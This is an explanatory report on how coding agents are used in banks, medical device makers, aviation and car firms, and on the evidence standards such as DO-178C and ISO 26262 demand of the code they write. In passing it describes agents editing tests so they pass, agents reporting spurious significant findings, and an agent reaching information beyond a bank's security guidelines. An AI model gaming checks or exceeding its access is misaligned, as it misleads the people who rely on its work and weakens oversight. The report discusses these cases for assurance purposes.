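# Coding agents in regulated industries and the assurance of the code they write

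## Coding agents and software that must be assured

A coding agent is a program that runs a large language model (a neural network that produces text, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) in a loop with software tools that let it read a codebase (all of a project's source code), edit files, and run commands and tests until a task is done. Banks, car suppliers, medical device makers, aviation firms and public bodies now use coding agents to write, test and change software. Under the rules that apply to these organisations, the software must work, and they must also be able to prove that they built, checked and approved it in a prescribed way. This proof is meant to provide *assurance*, which is confidence, justified by recorded evidence, that the software does what it must and nothing harmful.

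Much of this evidence concerns which people wrote, checked and signed off on a piece of code. A signature on a code review is weaker evidence if nobody read the code.

### From code completion to agents

eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large shared IT systems for borders and policing, traces AI help with programming back some thirty years in its survey *Generative AI in Software Development*. The survey starts with Microsoft's IntelliSense, an editor feature that suggested ways to finish the line a programmer was typing. Language models began completing code in 2020, followed by chat assistants and then tools that could draw on a whole codebase rather than just the open file. Agents spread widely after Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in early 2025.

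With code completion, the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and so has the chance to see everything that enters the file. An agent instead works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds its output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

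The model only outputs text, and the harness carries out the actions, such as editing files, so the harness is the natural place for permissions and logs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The tests are also files in the project, so unless someone has locked them, the agent can make them pass and end the loop by editing the tests instead of the code.

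According to the same documentation, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session fills that space, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit early instructions. An engineer who starts a session by telling the agent not to change the alarm module cannot rely on that instruction hours later. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that loads at the start of every session. The documentation also describes step-by-step human approval as optional. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a second program screens most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. The person may then first see the change as a finished pull request, a proposed set of changes across many files, with the tests already passing. eu-LISA expects that such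 code, without stringent review, will lead to error-prone software with serious security gaps.

### What makes software regulated

Here, an industry is regulated if someone outside it can demand evidence of how its software was made. That power may come from a law, a standard that a law or contract makes binding, or a supervisory authority's right to inspect.

Makers of medical devices in the United States face all of these. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), in force since February 2026, makes the international standard ISO 13485 binding on them. It exempts most devices in the lowest risk class from the standard's design and development clause, but not those that run on software. If a maker breaks any applicable requirement, its device is legally "adulterated", even if it has never hurt anyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises the makers and inspects them.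 Under its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, inspectors visited all 20 registered makers of infusion pumps in a round that began in November 2011.

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which is nonbinding guidance, explains why testing alone is not enough to assure software. Only the simplest programs can be tested exhaustively, and a test run without errors may only mean the testing was superficial. Confidence therefore has to come from several sources together, including a controlled way of working. The FDA also analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those 242, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's first release. These figures are old, and they don't give a failure rate because they don't include a count of the changes that went well. Still, they explain why the FDA wants the whole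 system analyzed again after even a small change. This matters for coding agents because changing existing code is a large part of what people use them for.

### One requirement for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. A hypothetical requirement for one is that *the pump shall not infuse at more than 600 millilitres per hour*. This requirement guards against over-delivery, a hazard the FDA lists in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. The guidance recommends that the maker submit a safety case, which consists of a claim that the pump is safe, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

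The amount of evidence required depends on the software's *criticality level*, which a standard assigns according to the harm a failure could cause. In the FDA's current scheme, infusion pumps generally belong in the "Enhanced" documentation level, the higher of two. Aircraft and car standards have more levels. Because the level is based on potential harm, it does not drop when the agent that wrote the code has a good record.

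An agent could be used from the start, to draft the requirement from the hazard analysis or edit an engineer's wording. The danger is that it may choose between possible meanings without flagging the choice. For example, the wording may leave unclear whether the limit covers a bolus (the short extra dose a patient or nurse can trigger), or whether the pump should refuse a higher setting or cut it to 600 and continue. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, measured how often such ambiguity occurs. They had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic, several times each, and used a solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together) to find translations that differed in meaning. Twelve of the 64 requirements produced more than one meaning. In one example, the translations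 differed on whether a temperature range included its endpoints, 33 and 40 °C. After the model reworded the twelve requirements, each produced a single meaning, but the new wording can still be wrong, and five translations that agree may share a misreading. The evidence needed at this step is a record that a qualified person chose the meaning, along with the hazard the requirement addresses.

Next comes the code, perhaps a single line that rejects any requested rate above 600, which an agent can write in seconds. The maker then needs *traceability*, meaning recorded links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. The backward links deserve more attention than usual when an agent writes the code, because they expose code that no requirement asked for, such as an override for service engineers. The forward links would show that the bolus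 routine computes its own rate and never passes through the new line. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes how traces kept in separate documents fall out of date unnoticed, and proposes making each requirement an element of the code itself, so that a broken link can stop the software from building. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that nobody can ask an AI author afterwards why it did what it did. Someone can ask a new session, but the answer will be a reconstruction.

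Someone must then test the limit at 599, 600 and 601. An agent can write these tests too, but if it also wrote the code, the tests lack *independence*, which requires someone or something other than the author to check the work. Suppose the agent took "not more than 600" to mean "less than 600". Its code would make the pump refuse 600, and its tests would pass because they expect that refusal. This is a correlated error, a mistake that author and checker share. The FDA's 2002 principles call for expected results fixed in advance, testing independent of coding, and testers who use different tools from the coders. An agent that writes both the code and the tests fails the last condition. Useful evidence would be tests that someone derived from the requirement without seeing the code, a change history showing that the agent did not alter those tests, and a trial in which the tests fail after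 an engineer deliberately removes the limit.

The review record is harder to get right. A second agent can review the change, often well, but its independence is doubtful if it is just a new session of the same model. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a healthcare platform where separate agents reviewed all the code, and note that the builder and reviewers came from one model family and might share blind spots. The record should therefore name the reviewer, including the model and version if it was a machine, and state what the reviewer looked at.

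All of this belongs in an *audit trail*, a tamper-resistant record of who or what changed the software, when, why and with whose approval. An agent's own logs can supply part of that record. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. Anthropic explains that users can switch off the lines that mark a change as the agent's work. A firm that relies on either would need to copy the logs somewhere the developer cannot edit them and enforce the marking centrally.

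The last step is release. An agent could assemble the whole file and technically trigger the release, but the evidence needed is a decision by a named person with the authority to make it, tied to the exact version tested, because the manufacturer remains responsible for whatever it delegates. Financial rules also require segregation of duties, so no one person can both make a change and approve its release.

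The work up to the release has mostly been *verification*, checking that a piece of work meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the finished software is fit for its intended use, and a pump can pass verification but fail validation. If the maker sells the pump for newborns, a limit of 600 millilitres per hour does not protect them, even if the code enforces it correctly. Nor does the limit help if the pumping mechanism has drifted out of calibration and delivers more than the software commands, a fault the FDA also lists. An agent working with a simulated motor will not find that fault, so someone has to run a real pump.

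### AI in the product and AI as the author

The pump also illustrates the difference between two sets of rules that people often confuse. If it contained a trained model that used the patient's readings to adjust the flow, the product itself would contain AI. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly covers such systems. Its high-risk duties, such as those on training data, logging and human oversight, can apply where an AI system is a safety component of a regulated product.

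In the invented case there is no model in the pump, only a line that compares two numbers. That an agent wrote the line does not turn the pump into an AI system. The rules that apply are the ordinary ones for device software, which long predate coding agents. A company that mixes the two up can go wrong either way, by treating its AI Act paperwork as cover for its generated code, or by concluding that code outside the Act needs no particular evidence. (Both situations can of course occur together, when an agent writes the code around a medical model.)

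### The compiler comparison

Programmers stopped reading the machine code beneath their programs long ago, and one might expect them to stop reading source code too. Ferris and Bonilla take this precedent seriously. FORTRAN began translating formulas into machine instructions in 1957, and once checking each instruction became impractical, engineers relied instead on proofs of correctness, standard test suites, checks on individual translations, and eventually verified compilers. Ferris and Bonilla also say the analogy is limited, and one-for-one translation of a precise language is indeed much easier to trust than code written by an agent.

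Unlike a compiler's input, a request to an agent usually has no defined meaning, and the model fills the gaps with whatever reading is most common in its training data. *Djinnlang*, a programming language proposed in 2026, puts a language model inside a compiler, but requires that the specification be unambiguous and that other parts of the toolchain check the model's code and proofs. People would then almost never need to read the code. They would instead need to write the unambiguous specification, which for the pump means settling every question about boluses and endpoints beforehand.

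A compiler also gives the same output for the same source, version and settings. So do the older generators that turn a control diagram into code. This repeatability helps make it possible to qualify a tool, which means showing that its output needs no separate check. A coding agent's output varies between runs. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) writes an agent's result as $Q = \mathcal{A}_r(D, \Xi)$, where $r$ is the prompt and its context, $D$ is the data supplied, and $\Xi$ is the randomness in the model's responses and in the outputs of its tools. Because of this randomness, a good result from one run is weak evidence about the next, and assurance has to apply to the particular code a run produces.

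Unlike a compiler, a coding agent can rewrite the tests used to check its work. The study by Gunsilius and colleagues is about statistics, but it gives an idea of how much less reliable a check can become when its result feeds back into the work. They gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects in it and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant one between 54% and 98% of the time, where a valid test would do so about 5% of the time. The prompt invited this, and a pump maker's prompt would not, but "make the tests pass" also invites an agent, to some extent, to produce the desired result whether or not the code is correct.

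In some ways a human programmer is a closer precedent than a compiler, since people also guess at vague instructions, vary from day to day and can weaken a test. Independent review developed to deal with these problems. An agent fits neither precedent well because it is too variable to qualify like a compiler, and nobody can train it, question it or hold it responsible like an employee.

### Kinds of evidence about generated code

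Researchers have used several methods to study whether generated code has more defects than other code and whether the usual checks catch them. Company statements and surveys can show where agents are in use and what their users believe about them, but they provide little evidence of how good the code is. Laboratory tests measure how a given model performs on fixed tasks by counting how often its code meets a known specification or contains a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit.

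In experiments, researchers randomly assign developers to work with or without AI, so they can test whether the AI caused a difference in speed or defects. Records from real projects cover far more code and show how often maintainers accept, repair or undo an agent's changes. But developers in real projects choose which tasks to hand over, and if they hand over the easy ones, the agents will look better than they are.

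Case reports and incidents show how things go wrong in practice, including in ways that no experimenter thought to test, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and they state that their study does not establish that the workflow led to fewer defects. Trials of new assurance methods can show whether a particular check catches the defects it is supposed to catch, at least when the researchers planted the defects and so know where they are.

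## Where coding agents are in use: company statements, press reports and surveys

Large banks have told the public much more about which employees may use AI coding tools than about which code those tools have changed. Which code has changed matters more for assurance, because a bank's software ranges from a chart on one trader's screen to the systems that move customers' money.

### Four banks, four kinds of limit

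PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (November 2026) compares the approaches of four banks. Goldman Sachs restricts who may use the most capable tools. BNY lets nearly everyone build, but on its own platform. Deutsche Bank holds developers responsible for whatever they commit (add to the shared codebase), and MUFG has rebuilt the tool itself. Only Goldman's policy was new when the article was published.

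For months, Goldman's traders and bankers, as well as its engineers, could use Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools. Bloomberg reported on 2 November that the bank had updated an internal guideline in October to reserve the advanced coding tools for engineers. Cornelißen's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) draws on that report and other coverage. The "strats", quantitative developers who work between the trading desks and the technology department, keep their access. The traders and bankers have no in-house substitute for now and are working more slowly again.

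They had used the tools to watch clients' trading flows, model positions and produce text and charts. Someone may trade on a position model, and if the model counts a holding twice, the bank can lose money even though the code never ran in a production system. A faulty spreadsheet can cause the same kind of loss. As late as July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, was praising this sort of "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing what they want and never touch the code. Staff then passed their solutions to the developers. This put a professional between the prototype and the bank's systems, but it would not have protected the bank from errors in a tool that a trader kept using without handing it over.

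According to PYMNTS, the bank's reasons for the change were productivity and risk management. Cornelißen considers this explanation weak and thinks the problem has more to do with rules and training.

Goldman Sachs is piloting an autonomous software engineering program, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026). Argenti said in October that agents make developers "managers of managers" (Constantin, 2026, *Goldman’s Marco Argenti*). If he meant that developers will direct agents that direct other agents, there will be two layers of agents between the person responsible for a change and its code.

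BNY builds its controls into its platform, Eliza, according to OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to the bank and so has an interest in a flattering account. Employees must complete training before they can use Eliza to choose models, write prompts, and build and share agents. The platform enforces permissions and records activity. One board reviews proposed uses of data, and another reconsiders each project before it goes into production. At first employees could build agents only for themselves. Certain teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues, a cap that limits how far a faulty agent can spread through sharing.

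OpenAI counted 20,000 BNY employees building agents in December 2025, but most of its examples are not software development. One agent reviews supplier contracts, and another answers questions about staff benefits. This helps reconcile BNY's openness with Goldman's restriction, because BNY's employees build assistants within set limits, while Goldman removed its traders' access to a tool that can write and run almost any program.

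The number of tools involved is also smaller than it may appear. OpenAI put the number of live uses on Eliza at just over 125. PYMNTS reported that BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through Eliza, but the bank's own page, *Technology & Innovation*, mentions the 400 alongside Eliza and gives predictive analytics, automation and anomaly detection as examples.

BNY has coding agents among what it calls its "digital employees". These have their own logins, and each instance belongs to a particular team so that none has broad access to the bank's information. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that one of them can find a flaw in code, write the patch and submit it to a manager for approval. CIO Dive (2026) describes BNY's "digital engineers" as fixing low-complexity code.

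The separate login at least lets an auditor see whether the author and approver of a change were different. If an agent works under a developer's name and the same developer approves the result, the log shows one person in both roles. With its own login, the agent appears as author and the manager as approver. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the bank also logs the agent's rationale for every action. The model writes that rationale, so it is better evidence of what the agent reported than of why it acted.

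Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers, according to PYMNTS. Reeves (2026), who heads the bank's engineering platforms, names GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*. Developers use the assistants to write code, find mistakes, generate test cases and understand unfamiliar code in old languages. Reeves writes that they may never deploy generated code without review and remain accountable for every line. In July 2026 the bank was still preparing for agents.

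Reeves also says that developers at first accepted only selected suggestions, but that newer models can handle whole design and coding problems and now help materially with code review. It is harder for a developer to answer for a large change that models wrote and helped to review than for lines accepted one at a time. The bank's rule makes clear who is accountable for a defect, but it doesn't ensure that the developer understood the code.

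According to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*, the Japanese bank MUFG found Claude Code too effective at accessing information and bypassing the bank's security and compliance guidelines, and designed its own version of the harness. A Japanese version of the story, *MUFG、コンプライアンス対応の「Claude Code」を開発*, adds that Stu Taylor, who leads AI for the bank's global markets business outside Japan, considers publicly available harnesses hard to control.

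A plausible reason is that an agent can usually open whatever its user's account can open. A guideline telling staff to stay out of a folder may work with people, who know the guideline and rarely look, but it does not stop a program that searches every file it can reach for something useful. Human approval of the finished change does not help much either, because the approver sees the new code but perhaps little of what the agent read while writing it. A bank that owns the harness can block access to forbidden files, but it also has to maintain and check the harness.

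### Citi and JPMorgan

Citi gave GitHub Copilot to its 40,000 developers and then began to add Devin, an agent made by Cognition, according to American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*. The bank's chief technology officer, David Griffiths, said Copilot in effect auto-completes parts of a task, while Devin is more autonomous.

Citi also runs an automated code reviewer, Citi Squad. The bank estimated that it had completed 740,000 reviews and was saving about 100,000 hours a week. Spread over a year, 740,000 reviews come to about 14,000 a week, so each would have to save seven hours, which is hard to believe of a code review. American Banker's *#37 How Citi's CIO scaled AI to 182,000 workers* later put the count at 1.5 million reviews, with the saving still at 100,000 hours a week. The figure looks more like an assumed saving per developer multiplied by the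 number of developers. It equals 2.5 hours a week for each of 40,000 developers, and Reeves mentions savings of 1.5 to 2.5 hours a week at Deutsche Bank. An auditor would learn more from the number of defects the reviewer caught and missed than from an estimate of time saved.

Citi has a newer platform, called Arc, for building agents. Citi's developers get access first, to build agents for specific, well-defined uses. Citi promises to monitor every agent and keep it auditable.

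JPMorgan encourages use most openly. According to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, the bank asks its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to work with AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. Internal systems class employees as "light" or "heavy" users, and the results may influence performance reviews. This gives developers a reason to use an agent for changes that would be safer to make by hand, and perhaps to keep output they should delete. It also makes the usage figures weaker evidence, because people who know their use is being tracked will tend to increase it.

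In *Scaling community led learning at enterprise level in the age of AI*, Haus and Reid (2026), two of the bank's technology leaders, say the tools' uses include automating routine tasks and speeding up modernisation, upgrades and cloud migration.

### Medical devices

In *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*, two software staff at StarFish Medical, which develops devices for other companies, describe how they use AI. They have used it to draft templates for unit tests (tests of one small piece of code), explain compiler errors, write code comments, and describe what "SOUP" does. SOUP, or software of unknown provenance, is software that a device maker includes in its product without having developed it under its own controlled process. The staff also consider AI suitable for writing small helper functions, since a developer can review a short function properly.

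The worst problem they report began when a developer asked the AI for code comments, which are notes that the compiler ignores. Programmers often disable an old line of code by turning it into a comment, and the AI turned one such line back into working code. The line defined a variable with the same name as another that the rest of the program used. The calculation used the wrong variable and returned 0.

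A fault like this could be dangerous in the infusion pump described earlier. If the calculation added up the total dose so far, a result stuck at 0 would never reach the limit, and the pump would go on infusing. Permitting AI for "documentation only" therefore doesn't keep it from affecting the product unless something stops the tool from editing code. For changes that are meant to touch only comments, a simple script can compare the compiled program before and after, since the two versions should be the same apart from debugging information.

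StarFish has two rules of its own. AI must not change code without the developer's knowledge, and developers should discard any generated code they do not understand, even if it works. The second rule is stricter than Deutsche Bank's demand for accountability, and it limits how much an agent can usefully produce, since developers need time to understand a change of several thousand lines. The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied took nearly the opposite approach, using agents as reviewers. StarFish's article is one company's account of its own practice, on a site that also promotes its services, so it is not evidence of what is normal among device makers.

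### Cars, aircraft, defence and public bodies

The car supplier AUMOVIO has run a pilot with generated code, but that is not the same as using it in cars on the road. The banks' experience is a poor guide to braking systems, flight controls or weapons, because a bank can often reverse a wrong payment the next day. If an aircraft maker has bought Copilot licences, its engineers may be using the tool for scripts that sort test results rather than for code that runs on aircraft.

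The public body eu-LISA cites its move to a "software factory" approach as its reason for studying generative AI in software development. It lists possible uses from requirements to maintenance, including finding contradictions between documents, translating programs into newer languages, and generating realistic test data when developers are not allowed to use real data. The last of these would be useful to eu-LISA because its systems hold records on travellers and suspects. The list does not cover what the agency has done with these tools.

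### What the agents are working on

Most of the uses in these accounts fall outside the most critical software. Goldman's traders made internal tools. StarFish mostly uses AI for tests, comments and explanations, and BNY's digital engineers make simple repairs. JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank both mention old systems, which their developers have to understand before replacing them. Only StarFish's account deals with code that could directly injure someone, and the company limits AI to small pieces of code.

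That is only partly reassuring, because the categories are less separate than they sound. A bad test, for example, never runs inside the product but can still let a serious defect into it.

Migration may be the most deceptive task, because it seems to add nothing new. A bank might, for example, ask an agent to translate a forty-year-old interest calculation into a modern language. If the old program rounds half a cent down, for an undocumented reason, and the new one rounds it up, both will look correct to a reader, and tests that the agent derives from the new code will pass. Finding the difference requires running both versions on the same accounts and comparing the results to the cent. The old program's behaviour is in effect the specification, and the people who could explain it may have retired.

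### When a supplier drops out

A firm can also lose access to a coding agent for reasons unrelated to the quality of the agent's code. Goldman Sachs removed access to Claude for its bankers in Hong Kong, according to a single unnamed source cited in The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. The Financial Times, which first reported the story, said the bank had consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly, and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic product. A ban on all Anthropic products would include Claude Code.

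For defence contractors, the risk comes from their customer, the Pentagon, which has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation followed a dispute in which Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California in August found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

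The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. This reasoning could also affect contractors that use another vendor, because any company that hosts a model can change it.

If the contractor loses its vendor, the code the agent has already written will still run, because it is ordinary source code that doesn't need the model. But the contractor could no longer change that code as quickly as before. It would have to move its standing instructions and permissions to a new tool and repeat any trials that had led it to trust the old one. How difficult this is depends largely on whether its own engineers understand the code, which is another argument for StarFish's second rule. Access to several models also helps. BNY, for instance, uses OpenAI's models and is adding Google's Gemini to Eliza, according to EMARKETER's *BNY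 partners with Google Cloud on AI agents*.

### Surveys and the meaning of "use"

Surveys cover more firms than the few that publicise their policies. In a 2026 benchmark report by the software company Cortex, which eu-LISA cites, 85% of respondents used AI coding assistants to write new code, 73% to restructure existing code, and about 60% for testing and documentation. The respondents were software engineers in general, so the figures do not show how common these uses are in regulated industries. They also do not show how much each engineer uses the tools, since one who generates a single function a month counts the same as one who generates nearly all their code.

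An American Banker survey covers a regulated industry, but its answers concern AI agents of every kind, including those that deal with customers or payments. EMARKETER reports that 18% of the bankers who responded said their bank was actively deploying "agentic AI" and 33% said it was testing it in pilots, while 70% expected it to have a significant or game-changing effect on the industry. The responses come from individual bankers, so the 18% figure may not mean that 18% of banks are deploying agents. Still, it suggests that deployment is less common than the announcements from Citi and JPMorgan might imply. Both have technology staffs larger than the entire workforce of most banks.

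The companies' own numbers have a similar weakness. More than 80% of the 180,000 Citi employees with access to its AI tools use them "regularly", but this covers all the bank's AI tools, and most of those employees do not write software. Constantin reports that Goldman's Argenti put 12,000 staff in the bank's first AI "wave", a term that does not correspond to any defined measure. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to treat claims of AI adoption sceptically because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return.

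Firms also choose what they disclose. The favourable accounts of BNY, Deutsche Bank and Citi come largely from the banks and their suppliers, while Goldman's change of course became public because Bloomberg reported on an internal guideline. A bank would have little reason to announce that it had tried an agent on its payment system and given up, or that its agent had caused an expensive mistake.

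Even a precise count of users is a poor measure of how much generated code reaches customers. Developers with access may never open the tool, or may discard or rewrite what it produces, and reviewers may reject what remains. To find out how far a bank depends on generated code, a supervisor would have to ask what share of last quarter's released changes an agent had drafted, in which systems, and how many later needed repair.

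## What aircraft and car standards require of generated code

Aircraft and car makers, unlike banks, work to standards that list the evidence safety-related software needs before it goes into service. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European partner EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Car makers use ISO 26262. Both standards are older than coding agents, and neither forbids them. How much they require of an agent depends mostly on how thoroughly someone else checks its output.

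### Levels and objectives in DO-178C

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the regulations. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce the records to prove it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the same condition in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

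The level is DO-178C's measure of criticality, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions, and conditions within decisions |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
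| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |

Rapita's figures for the objectives that need independence are probably too high. Other counts are three lower at every level (30, 18, 5 and 2 for levels A to D). By either count, the standard lets the person who wrote the code do most of the checks at levels B to D.

Much of what level C requires and level D omits concerns the source code. At level D, nobody has to review the code or measure how much of it the tests exercise, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design. An agent's code, like a person's, could therefore be used in flight without anyone having read it, as long as it passed tests against the high-level requirements. Failures at this level have minor effects.

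From level C upwards, the developer needs two-way traceability through an extra layer, the detailed low-level requirements between each high-level requirement and the source code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project in which an automatic generator produced most of the code and engineers wrote by hand the parts that joined the subsystems. They then documented how the code traced back to the design, and ran a static analysis tool to check that the code followed the coding standard and was accurate and consistent.

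Software can do some of these checks much better than others. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) gives MISRA C++ as an example of the coding standard that DO-178C requires a project to define. Such a standard consists largely of rules that a program can apply the same way every time. A program can also confirm that each requirement is linked to a function. Checking whether the function meets the requirement is harder for software because it depends on what the requirement means, and an agent can just as easily link a requirement to a function that doesn't meet it.

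### Full coverage and the missing requirement

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A *decision* is a point where the program chooses what to do, and its *conditions* are the true-or-false facts the choice depends on. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Take an invented requirement for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to press its weight onto the wheels. The spoilers shall rise when the pilot has armed them (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). In code, this is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

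| Test | A: armed | B: weight on left | C: weight on right | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with $n$ independent conditions typically needs $n+1$ tests instead of $2^n$, so ten conditions need about 11 tests rather than 1,024.

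Using only four tests can miss an error. In C and most other languages, "and" takes precedence over "or", so if an agent forgets the brackets in "A and (B or C)", the computer evaluates "(A and B) or C". All four tests still pass and still achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. The two versions give different results only when A is false and C is true, and none of the four tests covers that combination. It occurs on every take-off run, when the spoilers are not armed and the wheels carry the aircraft's weight, and the faulty code would raise the spoilers. If the tester had replaced test 2 with one where only C is true, coverage would still have been complete and the test would have failed.

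A faulty decision can at least be tested, but measuring coverage cannot reveal code that is missing. Suppose a second requirement is that the spoilers shall stay down while the throttles are above idle, so that a pilot can abandon a landing and climb away. If the agent overlooks this requirement, the code will contain no condition about the throttles, the four tests will exercise all of it, and the coverage report will still show 100%.

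A test written from the throttle requirement would expose the gap. For this reason, DO-178C has developers write tests from the requirements first and then measure how much of the code those tests reach. If an agent writes the tests by reading its own code, it will omit the throttle test too.

Coverage can reveal code that no requirement calls for. When tests derived from the requirements never reach some piece of code, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. An agent told to "raise coverage to 100%" can hide the problem by writing a test just to run that code.

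A test can also run code without checking it. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test calls the function twice and compares the results, using the second as the "expected" answer. It can't fail, even if the temperature is wrong, but it would count fully towards coverage.

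### When a tool needs qualification

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. A compiler usually doesn't need qualification because developers verify its output by testing the compiled program. Qualification is meant to ensure that a tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

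A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The committee behind it wanted to encourage automation, because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, as Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains. DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the developer uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other process as well.
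- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the developer claims credit only for what the tool itself checked or produced.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. (Some web pages mention only three levels, perhaps because there are three criteria.) Rapita Systems sets them out as a grid:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
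|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If nobody verified the level A code an agent writes, the agent would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1. Its supplier would have to develop it with roughly the rigour of flight software, including requirements, a reviewed design, and tests with coverage analysis. The realistic alternative is to leave the agent unqualified and verify the code it writes.

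The tests an agent writes do not become part of the aircraft's software. Such an agent resembles Pothon's example of a criterion 3 tool, a program that turns test cases into test procedures, for which the developer claims only that the procedures are correct. A criterion 3 tool of this kind must be qualified to TQL-5, even for level A software. If an engineer reviews every generated test against its requirement, the agent needs no qualification.

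An agent that reads the test results and declares a pass would also need TQL-5 if nobody checked its verdicts. If the firm argues that an engineer can skip part of the code review because the agent found nothing wrong with the code, the agent falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 at levels A and B. Pothon explains that the requirement is stricter because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, and the firm has removed one of them.

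The grid ranks a tool that misses errors as much less dangerous than one that inserts them. This is reasonable when different tools or people write and check the code, because the checker can only miss an error if the writer has separately made one. It is less reasonable when one agent does all three jobs, because it can carry a single misreading through each of them, as in the pump example.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

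ISO 26262 covers tools in part 8, clause 11, and starts from how a firm uses a tool. The process has two steps, which Renesas calls evaluation and qualification. In the evaluation, the firm answers two questions, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines as follows.

*Tool impact* is TI1 if the firm can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the firm has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's wrong output, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. The standard gives no percentage for "high" or "medium", so the firm has to argue for its rating.

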